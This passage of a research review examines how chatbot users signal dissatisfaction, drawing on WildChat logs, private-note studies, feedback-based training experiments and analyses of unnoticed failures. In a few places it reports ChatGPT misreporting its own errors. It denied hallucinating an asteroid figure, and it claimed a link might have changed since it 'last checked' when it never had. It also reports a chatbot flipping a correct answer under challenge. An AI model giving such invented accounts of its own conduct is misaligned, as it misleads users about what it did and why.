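| Suggests why the error happened | Ascriptive B-event question | "did you hallucinate?" |
| Expresses dissatisfaction | Direct complaint | "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister" |

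One user asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for a paragraph about Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec, a Canadian case in which a patient won the right to refuse treatment that was keeping her alive. ChatGPT wrote that the case was about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user replied with only the name of the case and got much the same answer. Less than half a minute later, the user opened a new chat and asked again. This time ChatGPT wrote that the case was about a girl whose parents had refused blood transfusions.

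The user then corrected it three times:

1. A 13-word message said that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care. ChatGPT agreed, but wrote that Nancy B. was in a vegetative state and that her husband wanted her feeding tube removed.
2. The user replied, "no she chose to withdraw care herself". ChatGPT thanked the user for the clarification and then wrote that she was in a coma and could not make decisions.
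3. The user pasted in about 175 words, which match a published account of the case. ChatGPT paraphrased them, and the user moved on to the moral issues.

Two short corrections failed, and the third succeeded because it contained the answer. The restart, which looks like a first request in the log, was the user's third attempt at the same paragraph.

Later in the conversation, ChatGPT wrote that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her decision, which contradicted the pasted text. This time the user just asked for a rewrite that left out her family. This request was also a revision, but a search for words such as "wrong" or "incorrect" would have missed it.

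Another user typed some lines from a hymn, without a question, and ChatGPT named the wrong hymn. The user answered "thats not the right song" and then "thats wrong" before typing "THE HYMN IS BABYLON IS FALLEN". When the user later asked for the lyrics, ChatGPT twice gave the wrong words, and the user again said they were wrong without correcting them. Erdal interprets withholding the correction as a way to hold the chatbot responsible for something it ought to know. Typing "wrong" may also just take less effort than typing three verses, which the user eventually did when ChatGPT asked for them.

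Users who asked what caused an error got unreliable explanations. The person who asked "did you hallucinate?" had caught ChatGPT giving the wrong number for an asteroid. ChatGPT replied that the mistake was an error in the information provided, not a hallucination. In another chat, it suggested that a bad link to a laptop's driver page might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning that the chatbot gives the kind of explanation a person would be expected to give, without any memory of why it produced the error.

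A challenge can also make an answer worse. Erdal describes an example from an earlier paper by Pütz and Esposito, who asked a chatbot whether 9791 was a prime number. It said no. When they asked whether it was sure, it apologised and correctly said yes. When they asked again, it went back to no. A user who knows an answer is wrong but doesn't know the right one cannot assume that a changed answer is better.

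Erdal's method of selecting these 24 conversations favored persistent users. Erdal kept only English conversations with at least three user messages, and removed any that contained a block of code from ChatGPT or a lot of toxic language. That left 97,729 of WildChat's 990,372 conversations. Erdal found four suitable cases by searching users' messages for words such as "wrong", 19 by searching for two apologies in a row from ChatGPT, and one by chance. People who objected once and left could not qualify, so the total doesn't measure how common such disputes are.

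### Why a complaint is hard to learn from

If users point out what is wrong with an answer, a developer might train the next model on their messages instead of paying people to rate answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued for this in a 2024 paper, *Naturally Occurring Feedback Is Common, Extractable and Useful*. Like several teams before them, they used a classifier to find feedback in users' messages, then trained a model on the positive examples. But users rarely thank a chatbot that has satisfied them. In WildChat, re-attempts with feedback outnumber positive messages by about 21 to 1.

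Jin and colleagues tried to learn from the re-attempts. They gave a model the original answer and the user's follow-up and had it write an improved answer. For "i said 2000 + word", the improved answer would be a longer essay. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite, y⁺, to the original, y⁻, by increasing the average value of

log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

In this formula, π(y) is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the conversation so far and a summary of the user's preferences, and π₀(y) is the same probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the training separates the two answers. The formula's value rises as training increases the probability of the rewrite relative to that of the original.

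This works only if the rewrite is better, and with many complaints it may not be. A model has to guess what "Best" means. Some users are also mistaken. In one of the student conversations, the student said three times that ChatGPT's correct answer was wrong, and ChatGPT kept to it. A model trained to accept every objection would learn to abandon correct answers.

A model can learn the wrong lesson from even a reasonable complaint if the complaint adds a requirement. In the wedding-speech example, the brother mentions his one-minute limit only in his second message, so the first speech may have been a good response to the first prompt. Training the model to prefer the short version would teach it that people who say nothing about length want a one-minute speech. The summary of preferences helps if this user always likes short answers, but not if the limit applies only to this wedding.

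Another problem with Jin and colleagues' data is that each complaint follows an answer the user never saw. The researchers did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write new answers to go between them. If Llama's essay was already 2,000 words long, the complaint "i said 2000 + word" no longer made sense.

They discarded any rewrite that a reward model, a program trained to score answers, rated below the original, along with pairs that failed other quality checks. Training on the filtered rewrites raised scores by 23.4 points in tests based on WildChat users and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without filtering.

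Not all of those larger gains came from what users had written. The researchers also trained a model on rewrites produced without the original answer or the follow-up, which shows how much improvement is possible without the feedback. The first row of the table shows how often, as a percentage, a model judge simulating the user preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard benchmarks that mostly use single prompts.

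| Test | Before training | Rewrites without the follow-up | Rewrites using the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations from WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

On the WildChat conversations, using the follow-up added 5.7 points to the gain from rewriting alone. On the two benchmarks, it added about one point or less, though AlpacaEval's unadjusted score rose by 7.5 points, perhaps because the answers were longer. The judge in the first row was OpenAI's o3, not the people who had complained, so it could only estimate their preferences.

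Cleaner feedback may be easier to use. Jin and colleagues also took 10,000 flawed math solutions in which human annotators had marked the mistakes, and simulated a user who pointed to the first bad step without saying how to fix it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers report no comparison with rewrites made without the hint, so it is unclear how much the simulated feedback contributed. Annotators had also found the mistake for the simulated users, an advantage few real users have.

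## What users think but do not type

Developers can learn from a complaint only if the user types it. To find out what users don't type, Jin and colleagues asked 1,058 people to write private notes while they chatted with an AI model. In the dataset, *ThoughtTrace*, users named a fault in about 24% of their notes on the model's answers, but only about 4% of follow-up messages look like a second attempt at the same request. Most disappointed users continued with messages that could have come from a satisfied user.

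### Notes the model never saw

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each person chose two everyday tasks, such as planning or learning something, and had ten minutes for each. They chatted with one of 20 models without knowing which. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to smaller open ones.

Participants could click a button under each message they sent and write why they sent it. A button under each answer let them write their reaction, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. The model never received these notes. Participants could add them at any time, even after the ten minutes had run out.

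The dataset contains 2,155 conversations, 17,058 messages from users and chatbots, and 10,174 notes, so at least four in ten messages have no note. The median conversation has eight messages. Jin and colleagues give slightly higher totals in their conference abstract, which may explain why some of their breakdowns don't quite match the dataset's size.

### Few messages look like a retry

The table shows how GPT-5.4 labelled the users' messages. The last column leaves out first requests.

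| Kind of message | Number | Share of user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 2,248 | 25.2% | |
| Extension of the task | 5,086 | 57.0% | 76.3% |
| Completely new request | 1,112 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Re-attempt or revision | 262 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| New variation | 208 | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Jin and colleagues take this to suggest that "users rarely need to rephrase or retry their requests". The private notes partly support them. Overall, 72.2% of the reactions were plain approval, and the share rose from 67% at the start of conversations to 79% at the end. The models were also much newer than those in WildChat.

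In the earlier study of WildChat, which Chuanyang Jin also led, re-attempts made up 43% of follow-ups. The difference is probably due partly to better models and partly to a change in categories. The WildChat study had no category for extensions, so a message that added a detail had to count as either a re-attempt or a new request. In *ThoughtTrace*, the same message can count as an extension, which the instructions to GPT-5.4 define as a sign that the previous answer was "useful but not complete". GPT-5.4 was not given the previous answer, so it could not check whether that answer had been useful.

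### The nervous traveller

One participant was flying to Brazil for a conference and asked what to prepare. In a private note, they said they had little experience of international travel and worried about forgetting something important. The model gave a general checklist covering passports, visas, hotel bookings and clothes. The participant privately called it a helpful start but "too generic and cluttered", and added that it ignored the conference. They then asked for a checklist divided into preparations before the flight, packing, and things to do on arrival.

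This second message is a revision in the sense used here, because the traveller already had a checklist and wanted a better one. Someone who saw only the two messages would probably call it an extension, since a specific request follows a general one. The second message also leaves out one of the traveller's complaints, so a model could follow the new instructions perfectly and still produce a list with nothing about the conference.

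The traveller's behaviour was typical. The next table shows what people did after each kind of private reaction.

| Private reaction | Share of reactions | Extended the task | Re-attempted it | Asked for a variation | Made a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 72.2% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 14.8% |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.4% | 85.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Fault in relevance (missing or irrelevant content) | 11.9% | 79.3% | 10.6% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
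| Fault in style (tone, wording or layout) | 6.4% | 71.6% | 8.1% | 3.5% | 16.8% |
| Fault in scope (length, detail or breadth) | 6.1% | 83.9% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

When users named a fault in an answer, they re-attempted the task about 10% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they approved of the answer. If answers that got a follow-up drew the same mix of reactions as answers overall, about two-thirds of re-attempts came after a named fault. A re-attempt is therefore a fairly good sign of disappointment, but relying on it misses about nine in ten disappointed users.

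An extension is almost no indication of whether the user was pleased. By the same calculation, about 24% of extensions followed a reaction that named a fault, the same share as among all reactions.

These extensions make up roughly 19% of all follow-ups. If all of them were attempts to fix the fault, as the traveller's was, revisions account for about 23% of follow-ups rather than 4%. The real figure is probably in between, because some users ignored the fault. One person learning the piano privately complained of too many bullet points, but typed only a request to focus on jazz and classical music.

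Some of the faults may also be new wishes. Jin and colleagues' example of a relevance complaint is a note in which the user writes that the answer is clearer now but they would like specific hotels within their budget. Unless the user had already asked for hotels, the next message could be an ordinary extension.

About half of the named faults concerned style or scope. A benchmark that checks answers against a key would not detect them, even on the first prompt.

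### Complaints felt and complaints typed

Jin and colleagues also counted how much dissatisfaction reached the chat itself. In 1,985 of the conversations, they collected 1,000 private notes that expressed dissatisfaction. When GPT-5.4 read the answers together with the users' next messages, it found only 450 cases. This suggests that users typed fewer than half of their complaints, but the comparison is rough for several reasons:

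- A user can write a note on the last answer of a conversation but sends no message after it. About a quarter of all answers are last answers, so part of the gap comes from people who stopped.
- The researchers dropped notes and messages of fewer than six words. That removes "Too long" from one count and "make it shorter" from the other.
- They do not report how many of the 450 cases match one of the 1,000 notes. If GPT-5.4 mistook some contented users for unhappy ones, people typed even fewer of their complaints than the totals suggest.

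The counts come from a training experiment in which GPT-5.4 rewrote the disappointing answers using either the user's private note or their next message. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the rewrites. Its style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% with the messages and to 48.1% with the notes. The notes provided more than twice as many training examples, which may partly explain their 4.5-point advantage. Jin and colleagues also did not train on rewrites made without any feedback, although such rewrites had produced most of the gain in the WildChat experiment.

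### How the study may have shaped behaviour

Participants learned in the tutorial that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who expect to explain themselves may adopt clearer or more extreme preferences, because these are easier to write down. Asking people where and why they are dissatisfied may also prompt criticism they would not otherwise have thought of.

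Writing the notes could also have widened the gap between the complaints users had and the ones they typed to the model. Someone who has just written "too long" in a private box may feel less need to tell the model. The study had no comparison group that chatted without writing notes, so the size of these effects is unknown.

The time limit probably discouraged retries. A typical answer was 561 tokens long, or roughly 400 words, and participants had ten minutes to read several of these, type their own messages and write any notes. They were also choosing tasks for a study. The tutorial used planning a trip as its example, and travel accounts for 9.0% of the topics in *ThoughtTrace*, compared with 1.1% in WildChat. Someone who isn't actually going to Brazil can accept a generic packing list without asking for a better one.

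GPT-5.4 labelled both the messages and the notes, and Jin and colleagues report no check of its labels against human judgement. Greetings may have caused some errors. One participant typed "hello chat" before asking about a trip to Paris. If the greeting counts as the first request, the question about Paris looks like a completely new one. The user's second message was labelled a completely new request in 24% of conversations, and the third in 7%. Jin and colleagues attribute the fall to users settling into one task, but greetings may explain part of it.

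### Guessing what the user thought

A developer who has only the transcript might ask a model to infer the user's reaction. Jin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model read the conversation up to an answer, plus the user's next message if there was one, and wrote a sentence describing the user's reaction. Another model rated how closely the sentence matched the user's real note, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (the same meaning).

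The average score was 2.54, between "minimal" and "partial" overlap. The models did slightly better at inferring why a user had sent a message, averaging 2.93.

The models sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated users' satisfaction. One user asked for a quick meal before the gym, and the chatbot offered a recipe and asked whether to adjust it for someone with no microwave. The user replied that they had no microwave and asked for other suggestions. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user's private note was full of praise for the detail. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan, received a long answer with unrequested nutrition advice, and then asked for a five-day diet. Gemini inferred that this user was satisfied, but their note complained that they had not asked for nutrition or tips.

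Most readers would probably have made the second mistake too, since asking for a diet is an odd way to object to dietary advice. Jin and colleagues do not report how well people do at this task, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty is due to the models. Their scale also tests whether a guess contains the same details as the note. A model that correctly inferred approval but guessed that the user liked the layout rather than the recipe could still score badly.

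Predicting the user's next message was harder still. From the conversation alone, the three models averaged 21.6 out of 100, on a scale where 25 means minimal overlap. Adding the private notes raised the average to 30.6. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the most, from 21.3 to 35.5.

In one case, the notes helped all three models. A user who had received a five-day itinerary for Paris complained in a private note of too much data. Given that note, every model predicted that the user would ask for a shorter list, and the user did ask for the top three things to do. But Jin and colleagues used only notes that a model had rated as informative, which favours the notes. Participants could also write a note after sending their next message, and such a note might describe what they had already typed.

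Other teams have started using the dataset. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained simulated users on the notes, and *PersonaFactor* (2026) tested whether a model could recover users' stated reasons.

### Does the next message give dissatisfaction away?

A simpler test is whether a program can tell that the user was dissatisfied at all. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer.

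Each method's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, and recall is the share of all such messages that the method flags. The area summarises precision as the method flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

| Method | User's message only | Chatbot's answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained on part of the data | 33.1% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
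| GPT-5.1, given no examples | 25.9% | 20.3% | 19.9% |

BERT-small, a compact language model, did better than chance, but it did almost as well when given the chatbot's answer as when given the user's message. GPT-5.1 did better with the message than with the answer, and its performance dropped when it was given both. The dataset is small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the task easier for BERT-small.

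Two of the conversations show why the task is hard. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and then typed "5 more". The message looks like an extension, but the user had marked the previous ten as dissatisfying. A Japanese user asking about a television programme replied, "No, that's the one currently airing", but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying.

A user's next message reveals much more about their satisfaction when they are required to comment. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) trained a classifier to detect satisfaction, using chats in which users had to write feedback after a bad reply. Including the user's next message in the input raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On chats where feedback was optional, which the classifier had not been trained on, the next message raised a similar score only from 64.8 to 71.2.

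### Scoring satisfaction from transcripts

Researchers often have a model read a log and rate how satisfied the user was. They then compare its ratings with those of human readers. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), reviewers agreed with the model's scores in over 87% of cases. In *GAUGE* (2026), two models' ratings correlated with those of a three-person panel at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the panel members' ratings correlated with each other (0.85).

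But the reviewers and the panel were reading transcripts too. They can agree with a model because both are judging from the same polite follow-up, with no record of the user's private complaint. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four model judges with the users of a personalised research tool and found that the judges predicted satisfaction no better than a rule that always guessed the most common answer. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of customer-support chats, includes cases in which a model predicted a satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5 and the customer gave a 1.

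Even an accurate satisfaction score would not show whether the chatbot had completed the task. In *GAUGE*, 57.5% of conversations the panel rated as satisfied had failed at the task, compared with 57.3% of all conversations.

Most follow-up messages give a judge little evidence of whether the user was satisfied. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 follow-ups in WildChat. It classed 14% as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. Counting the neutral messages as signs of satisfaction would make ChatGPT look successful about 86% of the time, no matter how many of those users privately found fault with the answer.

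Leaving such messages unscored is one way to avoid this. The labelling rules in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of software developers' prompts, include a "cannot judge" label for cases such as a pasted error message with no comment. Under that rule, the nervous traveller's second message would receive no rating, which is more accurate than counting the traveller as satisfied.

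## Failures that users never mention

When a conversation ends after one answer, the log contains no reaction from the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures in the chatbot's answers in such conversations. The models flagged a failure in 63% of 100,000 WildChat conversations, and in most of those the user never objected. This is good evidence that counting complaints misses many bad answers, but much weaker evidence that the users left unhappy, because a log doesn't record why someone stopped typing.

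### Labelling the conversations in two rounds

Potts and Sudhof started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations. They removed immediate refusals and anything marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 at random from the rest. Each of them read 100 conversations to identify common kinds of failure. They used models for the full labelling, partly because checking a single conversation about complex code can take a person a lot of research.

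In the first round, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged the turns of each conversation with signals. Fifty of the signals describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as making a factual error, and 13 describe the user's, such as repeating a request. In the second round, a model received a short report of these tags, including where the three models had disagreed. It then sorted the conversation into one of four classes without seeing the conversation itself:

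- No failure.
- A visible failure, which the user noticed and reacted to, for example by correcting the chatbot or restating the request.
- An invisible failure, where the answer was wrong, off-target or inadequate and the user did not catch it or react.
- A mixed case, where the user reacted to some problems but not others.

To choose this method, the researchers compared Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as second-round judges on 10,000 conversations, giving them three different kinds of input.

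| What the judges received | Agreement on the four classes | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Report of the tags only | 94% | 0.84 |
| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 |

The judges agreed most when they could not see the conversation, probably because the report they both read already contained most of the interpretation. If all three models miss an invented quotation in the first round, the report will omit it and both judges will conclude that nothing was wrong.

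Much of the disagreement was in the first round, where the models' kappa was only 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.55 on whether it had missed the user's intent. The second round turns these uncertain tags into consistent verdicts, which may still be wrong. Checking them would require experts who know the right answers or, for questions of intent, the users themselves.

An earlier version of the paper describes a partial check in which Opus 4.6 re-examined 1,038 flagged conversations and confirmed 93% of the failures. The check relied on a model's judgment rather than users' own, and it could not find failures that the first labelling had missed.

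### Most invisible failures had no second prompt

Opus 4.6, the judge for the full sample, flagged 62,557 conversations as failures and classed 12% as visible, 79% as invisible and 9% as mixed. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system based on complaints and corrections would catch just 12% of failures. The figure should be closer to 21%, because users also objected to something in the mixed conversations.

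Conversations with only one user message, which the paper calls single-turn, make up 63% of the sample. (The match with the overall failure rate is a coincidence.) When Potts and Sudhof looked only at the longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. Combining that figure with the totals gives this approximate breakdown:

| | One user message | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 63,000 | 37,000 |
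| With any failure | 36,200 (57%) | 26,400 (71%) |
| Invisible | 36,200 | 13,200 |
| Visible or mixed | 0 | 13,200 |

The zero is an assumption, made because users who send only one message cannot react to the answer. If the judge classed a few of these failures as visible anyway, the failure rate for one-message conversations would be higher than 57%.

By this calculation, Potts and Sudhof's own figures imply that about 73% of the invisible failures come from one-message conversations, although they write that such conversations do not account for most of the failures. In about half of the longer conversations that failed, users reacted to at least one problem.

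The 63% failure rate can also include conversations that ended well. The judge decided whether a conversation contained a failure, and a user's correction is a sign of a visible failure. If the brother in the wedding example asks for a funnier speech and gets a perfect one, the judge could still flag the conversation. A benchmark that grades only the first answer could also count it as a failure.

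One popular template may have raised the rate too. While working on a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that many WildChat users had pasted in versions of a prompt that went viral in 2023. It told ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the results often seemed not to match what the user had specified. The template appears in 4,335 of the follow-up's 26,958 conversations, all from before October 2024, which is about a quarter of its conversations from that period. The exclusions listed for the original 100,000 conversations do not mention the template, so thousands of the failures may be the same failure repeated.

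Other samples have lower rates. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), for instance, 23.1% of 194 user-submitted conversations contained a failure, though its models, users and definitions were different.

### Walking away, going in circles and recovering

The second-round judge also sorted invisible and mixed failures into eight types, which Potts and Sudhof call archetypes. A conversation can belong to several. These five bear most directly on whether and how people revise their prompts:

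| Archetype | What happens | Kappa, tags only | Kappa, conversation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops without complaining, though the goal is unmet. | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is plausible but serves a different goal, and nobody points this out. | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user originally wanted. | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the chatbot keeps giving much the same answer. | 0.80 | 0.68 |
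| Partial recovery | Someone catches an error, but the correction only partly achieves the goal. | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The remaining three are the confidence trap (the user accepts a false answer stated with certainty), the contradiction unravel (the chatbot contradicts itself without acknowledging it) and the mystery failure, a category for anything else.

The walkaway was the most common of these failures. The judge applies this label when the final answer doesn't fully meet the user's need and the user sends no later message. But every conversation ends with no later message, so the label depends almost entirely on the judge's opinion of the last answer. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, they agreed on this label only 49% of the time. When they worked from the report of tags, they agreed 91% of the time, perhaps because one of the tags already recorded whether the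 user had abandoned the thread.

Silent mismatches are easier to recognise when the user has explained what they wanted. In *ThoughtTrace*, for example, the traveller noted privately that the checklist ignored the conference. WildChat has no such notes, so a judge has to infer the user's goal from the prompt, and a vague prompt may fit several goals.

The frequency of death spirals and partial recoveries doesn't indicate how often retries work, even though both involve second attempts, because Potts and Sudhof left purely visible failures out of the archetype counts. About 2,300 of the excluded conversations had originally been labeled partial recoveries. There is also no archetype for a full recovery, in which the user objects and then gets exactly what they wanted.

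The archetype counts depend heavily on the labelling procedure. In the earlier version of the paper, which derived the archetypes from combinations of tags, drift was the most common and the walkaway was "not especially prevalent". In the current version, the walkaway is the most common. The invisible share of failures was more stable than this ranking, at 78% in one version and 79% in the other.

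### Users who push back

In the follow-up study, Potts and Sudhof examined whether skilled users notice more failures. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's fluency with AI, from minimal to high, based on conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. After removing the Midjourney template and another large block of unusual traffic, they had 20,969 conversations.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
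|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Visible share of failures | 12% | 59% |

Potts and Sudhof found more failures in fluent users' conversations, and they attribute this partly to harder tasks and partly to users pointing out problems. In a regression that controlled for task complexity and conversation length, greater fluency predicted both more success and more visible failures. The researchers recommend that designers encourage people to question and refine answers, even if this makes the chatbot less pleasant to use in the moment.

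The link between fluency and visible failures comes partly from how fluency was rated. Sonnet 4.5 counted repeatedly refining an answer as evidence of fluency and passively accepting one as evidence against it. Users who objected were therefore more likely to receive a high rating, and their objections made the failures visible. An expert who typed one precise prompt, checked the answer and left would have had little opportunity to earn a high rating. Testing people's skill before they used the chatbot would avoid this problem.

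### Old prompts, newer models

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern holds for better models. They took 2,000 of the one-message conversations and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same prompts. They report that the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

The 41.7% is well below the 57% or more that the main results imply for one-message conversations. The paper labels the original answers in this test "GPT-4", so the sample may have left out GPT-3.5, which wrote most of WildChat's answers. In that case, the test compares the new models only with the stronger of the two old ones.

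A large improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Potts and Sudhof argue that their judges can reliably find failures in WildChat because the judges are much more capable than the models that wrote the answers. That advantage disappears when the judges assess answers from current models. Opus 4.6 may have been judging its own answers, and a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly is unlikely to detect the error.

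The earlier version of the paper used Opus 4.6 to predict whether the problems behind each flagged failure would persist with a substantially more capable model. Its answer was "probably" or "definitely" for 94% of them. The sample and the question were different, but that forecast is hard to reconcile with the fall of more than three-quarters found by running the new models, which was a better test than asking for a prediction.

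Potts and Sudhof also emphasise that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The design made this almost certain, because the users wrote their prompts in 2023 and 2024 and could not object to new answers they never saw. The test can show that newer models still make mistakes on old prompts, but not whether today's users would notice those mistakes, correct them or leave.

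The researchers did not simulate users' replies because they had no reason to think the simulations would be valid. The test therefore also cannot assess an answer whose value depends on the user's reply. A good chatbot might respond to the WildChat user who mentioned only buying an old car from a junkyard by asking whether they wanted help with the paperwork or the engine. Whether that question helped would depend on what the user said next. The researchers also sent the prompts straight to the models, without the search tools or saved preferences that a consumer product might add.

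### Did the user leave satisfied?

Suppose one person asks how many kilometres there are in 60 miles, reads the answer and closes the window. Another asks for a cover letter, finds it useless and also closes the window. Each log contains one prompt and one answer. A judge can check the arithmetic and criticise the letter, but cannot tell from the log whether the second person gave up, rewrote the letter by hand or sent it as it was.

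The label "invisible failure" covers several different cases. A user may believe a false answer and not notice that anything went wrong, or may recognise a bad answer and leave because another try doesn't seem worth it. Warning users about likely errors might help in the first case but would do little in the second. The judge may also be wrong about the answer, or may have applied a higher standard than the user needed.

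Search companies faced the same ambiguity years earlier. They had often treated a search without a click as a failure, until results pages began to display answers directly. Li, Huffman and Tokuda, in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, defined a good abandonment as a search in which the results page itself met the user's need, without a click or a refined query. According to a 2009 estimate for the United States, 36% of abandoned searches on phones and 14.3% on computers were probably good.

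In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues used searchers' own ratings to tell good abandonment from bad. They gave 60 people five quick tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score, and collected a satisfaction rating after each. Participants rated 194 of 274 tasks as satisfying (4 or 5 out of 5), even though 95% of the queries received no click. The tasks were designed to be answerable from the results page, so the high satisfaction rate doesn't carry over to ordinary searches, but the study does show that treating silence as failure can be badly wrong.

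Williams and colleagues also recorded what people did on the screen. Those who swiped further tended to be slightly less satisfied (correlations around −0.1), while total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction. A program that combined many such measures classified abandoned searches as good or bad with 75% accuracy, significantly better than one that used only the queries and the search session. Outside judges had more trouble, and the first two agreed 73% of the time (kappa 0.46) when given the query, a screenshot and the searches immediately before and after that query.

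People who read chatbot conversations may agree even less. In a check on 149 WildChat conversations, human annotators' ratings of interaction quality had a kappa of just 0.13, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the 2025 study of the same name by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. The study, by OpenAI and academic researchers, also included an automated measure of satisfaction. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains that this measure uses the user's next message to rate each interaction as good, bad or unknown, so it has no evidence to use when there is no next message.

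Newer logs don't solve the problem by themselves. *ShareChat* (2025), a public collection that runs to October 2025, includes an analysis of how completely chatbots met users' requests, but that is also a judgement about the conversation. The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) assesses individual answers more directly, using ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. Even these ratings would miss some failures, since someone who believes a false answer may rate it highly. In *GAUGE*, all 25 AI agents tested scored higher on satisfaction than on completing their tasks.

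A simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part, can at least record why it stopped. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), simulated conversations could end in satisfaction or abandonment. How often an assistant resolved tasks was almost unrelated to how often simulated users abandoned it (a correlation of 0.106). Claude Opus 4.8 had the most satisfied exits and also the most abandonments. Part of that pattern may come from the simulated users' stopping rules, which real people don't follow.

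Researchers could learn more from WildChat without contacting anyone. The log includes times and anonymised internet addresses, so they could check how often a one-message conversation is followed within minutes by a similar request from the same address. This search would find Erdal's user who opened a new chat about Nancy B. less than half a minute after a wrong answer. Such a restart would be strong evidence of dissatisfaction, but its absence would prove little, because the user might have gone to a search engine instead.

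The code and data are public, but no independent team appears to have published a reply to the paper or repeated the analysis. Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?*, an article about a podcast interview with Potts, describes how the company analyses conversations to find such failures. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the problem being common, so it would be more valuable to have the findings checked by people who could question the original users.

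## Whether extra prompts signal trouble or progress

A long conversation can be as hard to interpret as one that stops after a single answer, because the user may be struggling to get one thing right or may like the work so far and want more. In *MonitrLLM*, a study of students published in August 2026, conversations with follow-up prompts failed more often than single-prompt ones. In its own study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, treats refining an answer over several prompts as a sign of skill. The finding and Anthropic's view can both be right, because neither study tested whether another prompt improved the result.

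### Conversations that students judged themselves

The MonitrLLM researchers recruited 26 students through course announcements at one university in the northeastern United States and offered a raffle for six $50 gift cards. For two weeks, the students used ChatGPT as usual and submitted conversations through a browser extension. With each conversation, they gave its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The researchers encouraged them to submit at least one conversation a day and asked for ones they considered worth reflecting on, good or bad.

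The students sent 206 reports. After dropping conversations they could no longer open, the researchers analysed 194 from 25 students. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's own note or rating indicated an unmet goal.

Students sent at least one follow-up in 61.5% of the conversations. Of those, 30.0% failed, compared with 12.0% of the single-prompt conversations. Students sent an average of 6.11 messages in failed conversations and 3.12 in successful ones. The medians were 4 and 2, so a few very long conversations raised both averages, but the gap remained when the researchers capped the counts at 10, 15 or 20 messages.

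The failure rates correspond to 36 failures in 120 conversations and 9 in 75, for a total of 195 conversations, one more than the paper reports. If the conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would run from about 7 to 29 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each student contributed about eight conversations on average, so a few students could account for many of the failures. Students also chose which conversations to submit, and they may have remembered long struggles better than quick successes.

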